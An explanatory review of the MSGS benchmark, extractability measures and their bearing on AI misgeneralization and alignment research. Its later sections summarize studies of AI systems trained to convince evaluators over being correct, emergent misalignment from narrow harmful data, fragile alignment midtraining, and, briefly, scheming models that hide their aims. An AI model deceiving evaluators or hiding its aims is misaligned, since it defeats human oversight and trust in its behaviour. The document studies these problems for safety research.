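Charpentier and Samuel's own evaluation was much less promising. Over several fine-tuning runs, ELC-BERT averaged −0.26 on MSGS, with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.10 in the challenge results. A smaller version averaged −0.45 after more than 2,000 passes over 10 million words. Both did better than the challenge's RoBERTa baselines, which made 20 passes over the same corpora and averaged −0.66 and −0.67. But the models also differ from the baselines in design and training settings. LTG-BERT, which ELC-BERT is based on, reached −0.42 on 100 million words, so some of the improvement may come from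 LTG-BERT's design.

Samuel and colleagues' study allows a somewhat better comparison because it tested BERT and their own models in the same way. Their pretraining settings imply about 65 billion word fragments, or more than 100 passes over the 400 million words. Their standard model was designed for small corpora, yet it still averaged −0.47, well below BERT's −0.10. BERT had about eight times as much text, from books as well as Wikipedia. This comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition either, but it gives no sign that repetition can replace new text.

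Contextualizer suggests that how text is presented may matter. Its method varied the context of each piece of text 40 times, producing as many training samples as a 4-billion-word corpus would. Warstadt and colleagues report that this worked better than 40 ordinary passes over the same samples, but they do not give a separate figure for MSGS. If the advantage holds on MSGS, some of the effect that the 2020 experiment attributed to the quantity of text would come from variety instead.

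### How much the scores vary

The difference between ELC-BERT's two results, 0.10 and −0.26, is larger than many of the differences between models. Fine-tuning depends partly on random factors, such as the order of the training sentences and the starting weights of the added classifier. On an ordinary task, most runs learn similar rules because the labels rule out most of the alternatives. When the data fit two rules equally well, small differences early in training may determine which one the model learns.

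Samuel and colleagues therefore ran every model 20 times on each task, using five random seeds at each of four learning rates, but their averages were still not entirely stable. To test their lookup models without lookup, they had to put a simple extra layer in its place. They also added this layer to models that had never used lookup, to check that it gave no advantage. The average LBS of the two smaller models fell slightly, from −0.52 to −0.56 and from −0.55 to −0.57. The largest model's rose from −0.47 to −0.40, which they attributed to the high variation of MSGS results. Pretraining the largest model with lookup had raised its score only a little more, to −0.37, so that improvement is hard to interpret even though it passed their significance test.

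The 2020 experiment used three learning rates, but no repeated runs with different seeds were reported. That gives nine runs per task and inoculation level for each of the four smaller amounts of pretraining text, and three for RoBERTa-base. The broad pattern across 20 tasks is probably reliable because it appears at several inoculation levels, but a score for one model on one task is much less reliable.

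### Later readings

Bazin and colleagues list MSGS among the benchmarks for the first BabyLM round. For the second and third, they list only BLiMP, which pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones. Their overview covers only selected models and tests, so the organizers may still have used MSGS in those rounds. Unlike the earlier rounds, the third and fourth limited participants to 10 passes over the data, which would exclude ELC-BERT's training method.

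MSGS is not strictly a test of syntax, in their view, because a score does not show whether a model has learned a particular construction. They still find it useful for the debate about language acquisition, since a learner with an early bias towards syntactic rules might learn syntax more robustly. They read the BabyLM results as showing a weak syntactic bias in the ELC-BERT model trained on 100 million words and a surface bias in most other entries. They later write that language models "systematically align with surface over hierarchical generalization".

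The first part of this reading depends on a score of 0.10 that ELC-BERT did not maintain over repeated runs. "Systematically" is also too strong for MSGS. Most entries lean towards surface rules on average, but ELC-BERT scored 0.97 on one ambiguous task and −0.53 on another, and even models with a clear surface bias rarely use sentence length.

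## What ambiguous training shows about misgeneralization

A model misgeneralizes when its behaviour fits the training data but follows an unintended rule on new inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin. The coin was in the same place in every training level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

The safety report distinguishes misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers set a goal that only imperfectly represents what they want. In one example of misspecification, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but not at giving correct answers. The training signal in that experiment favoured the unwanted behaviour, whereas in the coin game it was neutral, because going to the usual spot also meant going to the coin.

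The worry about misgeneralization rests on four premises:

1. Training data often fit both the rule that the designers intend and another that they don't.
2. A model's performance on such data is the same whichever of the two rules it has learned.
3. The learner's inductive bias therefore decides which rule it adopts.
4. Test cases on which the rules disagree reveal the choice.

If all four hold, a perfect training score is poor evidence that a model will behave as intended elsewhere.

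MSGS offers no evidence for the first premise, because its designers made the data ambiguous on purpose. That evidence comes from ordinary datasets such as MNLI, which has few counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut. The second premise is true by definition when the data are exactly ambiguous. MSGS provides the most support for the third, because models fine-tuned on the same sentences learned different rules depending on their pretraining. It also illustrates the fourth, at least where scores are close to 1 or −1, since a score near zero can result from several different rules.

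The first premise may be stronger than necessary. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment, argues that a model may learn a simpler, unintended solution even when the data single out the right behaviour. This happened on a small scale in the MSGS inoculation runs, where models pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly kept to the surface rule even though 10 in 10,000 sentences contradicted it.

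Warstadt and colleagues did not discuss alignment. In a 2026 paper, safety researchers connected misgeneralization with three related studies, on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting, but did not cite MSGS. Applying MSGS to this argument is therefore an analogy that needs separate justification.

### What predicts the choice

Saying that a model followed the surface rule because of its bias explains little unless someone can measure the bias beforehand. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to measure it in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They call the feature that always determines the label the target feature, and a feature that usually accompanies it a spurious feature. They hypothesized that two quantities predict which feature a model uses: how extractable each feature is after pretraining, and how many training examples contain the spurious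 feature without the target.

They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL). Imagine a sender who knows the label of every sentence and a receiver who has only the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. Labels that the classifier predicts confidently and correctly cost almost nothing to send. A feature that the model picks up after a few examples therefore has a low MDL, while one that it learns slowly has a high MDL, even if the classifier ends up perfect in both cases. The measure of interest is a ratio:

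Relative extractability = MDL(spurious feature) / MDL(target feature)

A value above 1 means that the target is the easier of the two.

Lovering and colleagues first tried this on a small recurrent network, without pretraining, that classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences were counterexamples. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

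They then built 20 pairs of features from English grammar and fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one pair, the target feature is agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" creates a counterexample, because it breaks the agreement but keeps the singular noun. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and they raised the share of counterexamples in steps from 0 to 50%. For each pair, they recorded the lowest share at which the model became almost perfect, with an F-score above 0.99.

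Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was more extractable relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was clearly the easier feature, models used it without any counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn every target feature almost perfectly in isolation, so an inability to represent the features does not explain the differences between pairs for these two models.

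For RoBERTa, the MDL of the spurious feature alone predicted the result nearly as well as the ratio did, with a correlation of −0.73. The MDL of the target alone predicted very little (0.14), so the ease of the shortcut mattered more than the difficulty of the grammar. This fits the MSGS results, where RoBERTa models almost always followed title case but mostly ignored sentence length. Perhaps length is slower to learn, though Warstadt and colleagues did not measure this.

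Extractability may also explain the long gap in MSGS between passing the control tasks and preferring linguistic features, which Warstadt and colleagues attribute to learning which features matter. Control tasks measure only a classifier's performance at the end of training, so two models can both score close to 1 even if one needs far more examples to get there. Linguistic features might keep getting easier to extract well after the control scores reach their ceiling, and the preference might result from that. The twelve models Warstadt and colleagues released could be used to test this. If extractability is the full explanation, models with the same MDL ratio should show the same preference, however much text they were trained on.

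The 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues has two limitations. They acknowledge that they did not show that extractability causes a model's choice of rule. Testing this would require changing extractability, for instance by training a model on parsing first, and checking whether the choice of rule changes too. The training data also never contained the target feature without the spurious one, so a model could fit the data by answering 1 only when both were present. The tests on English sentences did not include examples with only the target feature either. The inoculation data in MSGS rule out answering 1 only when both features are present.

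*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports a similar result for 11 models fine-tuned on new relations derived from ones in their pretraining. The models generalized better when a linear probe could already read the original answers from the pretrained network. Even the fine-tuned models' mistakes tended to match the probe's output.

The bias seems to depend on the individual network as well as on its design and data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 278 pretrained models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning on the same task their generalization scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Timing may matter too, since *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes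 models that switch back and forth during pretraining between shallow pattern-matching and more general solutions. Both results make the MSGS curve less certain than its smooth shape suggests, because it has three models at each of its lower points and one at the top.

### Rewards and prompts in 2023

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) extended the design beyond ordinary fine-tuning by training GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels. The model had to continue a film review in a positive tone if the prompt had the target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and in a negative tone otherwise. Harder target features again required more counterexamples, which made up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in another and 50% in a third. But on prompts with only the target feature, the counterexamples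 had no clear benefit in most tasks, so the models may have learned that the spurious feature was unreliable without learning the intended rule.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested GPT-3 models through prompts, without further training. Each prompt contained 16 ambiguous examples, such as positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, followed by a positive restaurant review for the model to label. The models strongly favoured sentiment over topic. In textual inference and question answering, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow cues such as word overlap, while a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions favoured the intended feature.

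Averaged over the tasks, that second version followed the alternative feature in 30.5% of the decisive cases. An instruction that named the feature raised this to about 55%. Instructions worked least well against a strong existing bias.

### Behaviours that coincide in training

Current experiments apply the same design to behaviour that matters more directly to safety. In *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible…* (2026), Xu, Westover and colleagues studied when a model's existing behaviour survives training that never contradicts it. If a model behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, more training on good behaviour might or might not remove the bad behaviour. They mostly used a large Qwen model from Alibaba.

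In one experiment, each prompt contained a language tag and an instruction to respond according to it. The model already obeyed such tags before the researchers fine-tuned it on prompts whose tag was always English, with answers written by another model, GPT-4o mini. "Obey the tag" and "answer in English" fit this data equally well. After training, the model answered in English even when the tag was Spanish. GPT-4o mini itself obeyed Spanish tags, so the model was not imitating it by answering in English.

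In the reverse experiment, by contrast, a model trained with only Spanish tags still answered in English when the tag said English. When the training tags alternated between English, French and German, the model also obeyed a Spanish tag, which it had not seen in training, but it ignored that tag when the training tags alternated between English, British English and Scottish English. Across the experiments, variety in the tags made the switch much less common, though it did not always prevent it.

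Xu and colleagues suggest that a model may drop a condition when this "saves work". The model can ignore the tag if every tag is "English", but not if the tags vary. This cannot be the full explanation, because always answering in Spanish would save just as much work. They also point out that Qwen was trained on far more English than Spanish, but find that explanation unsatisfying too.

The Qwen experiment shows whether a model keeps a rule it already had, whereas MSGS shows which rule a model acquires when it has none for its task before fine-tuning.

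*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) comes closer to MSGS, because it varies the text a model is trained on before ambiguous training. In midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of text about a charter for its conduct. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit always led to the same action. The model followed the charter 90% of the time, but adding small amounts of conflicting data to the fine-tuning undid the effect. MSGS has no equivalent of this second test, so a model with a linguistic bias score of 1 could have an equally fragile preference.

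### Inoculation by prompt and by example

Training data sometimes show a wanted and an unwanted trait together. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make a model learn only the wanted one. For one of their nine setups, the researchers took dangerous recommendations about extreme sports and translated the answers into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

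One existing remedy is inoculation prompting. Researchers request the unwanted trait in the training prompt, for example with "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", then remove the request after training. The idea is that the request already accounts for the harmful content, so training puts less pressure on the model to become harmful by default.

Riché and colleagues replaced the request with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first trained it on harmful answers to other questions. They then attached it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept it fixed while a second adapter learned from the French data, and then removed the first adapter. The resulting model gave fewer harmful answers than one trained with inoculation prompting and kept a similar level of French. A randomly initialized adapter of the same magnitude did not help, so the effect depended on what the first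 adapter had learned. Across all nine setups, the adapters also did better on average, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

The inoculation data in MSGS are counterexamples to the surface rule. Inoculation prompting, despite its similar name, adds no counterexamples. It keeps the harmful answers in the training set and changes only the context around them. It can be used when nobody has clean examples, but the model must be able to show the unwanted trait on request.

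The prompt can also become a trigger for the unwanted trait. After inoculation prompting, Riché and colleagues could bring the trait back with prompts that resembled the original request, including some that negated it. They saw no such new triggers with the basic version of their adapter. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that any fixed pattern in the training prompts can make a trait conditional on that pattern. Inoculation prompting may therefore appear to work partly because models are tested without the pattern.

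The French setup also differs from MSGS in that a model can show both traits at once, by speaking French and giving harmful advice in the same sentence. When the two features in an MSGS test sentence point to different labels, the classifier's answer can match only one of them. In the French setup, learning less of one trait does not mean learning more of the other, and the methods that most suppressed the unwanted trait often weakened the wanted one too.

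### How far the analogy goes

The four premises concern the choice between rules that fit the same evidence, so they can apply to MSGS even though a grammatical feature is not a goal. The experiments with rewards and with the charter found similar patterns in behaviour that looks more like pursuing an aim. But an MSGS classifier only outputs 1 or 0, whereas the agent in the coin game steered through a whole level towards the wrong place. MSGS therefore cannot show how competently a model would pursue an unintended goal, or how much harm would follow.

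The fourth premise, which assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, is safe for an MSGS classifier but also becomes weaker for more capable systems. The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* describes scheming, in which a model hides its aims, as a kind of misalignment that is hard to select against by looking at behaviour. Even decisive test cases would not settle how such a model had generalized.

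Another practical difficulty is that a designer must know both rules in advance to build an MSGS task, and the most worrying unintended rule may be one that nobody has thought of. Measuring extractability doesn't solve this, because researchers must name a feature before they can measure how extractable it is. More varied training data can help even when nobody has identified the possible shortcuts, as the language tags illustrate, but it has to be the right kind of variety, and in that case three varieties of English were not enough. The MSGS method is therefore better at confirming that a model uses a suspected shortcut than at showing that it uses none.

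Preferences found on template sentences may also fail to carry over to real tasks. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that RoBERTa-base still relied on shallow cues in textual inference, despite its overall linguistic bias on MSGS. They argue that inference combines syntax, meaning and world knowledge, and that a preference for such a complex feature should take more data to develop. This explanation is plausible and fits the extractability results, but it implies that a good MSGS score is little guide to performance on harder tasks. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that the newer models OLMo 2, Llama 4 and GPT-4o still learn misleading associations between sentence structure and subject matter.

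Xu and colleagues' results raise a more serious doubt, because small changes in wording reversed some of them. A model trained on prompts that asked it to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked to, but a model trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when the prompt asked for animals. In a test of inoculation prompting, phrasing the request as a flag set to 0 or 1 removed the benefit, but paraphrasing the test prompt restored it. Xu and colleagues doubt that any short theory will predict such cases.

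Averaging over many tasks, as in MSGS or the 20 feature pairs of Lovering and colleagues, makes a general claim less dependent on how any one task is worded. But it does not help a developer predict what a particular model will do after a particular round of training. For that, the developer would have to test the actual prompts and several paraphrases of each.
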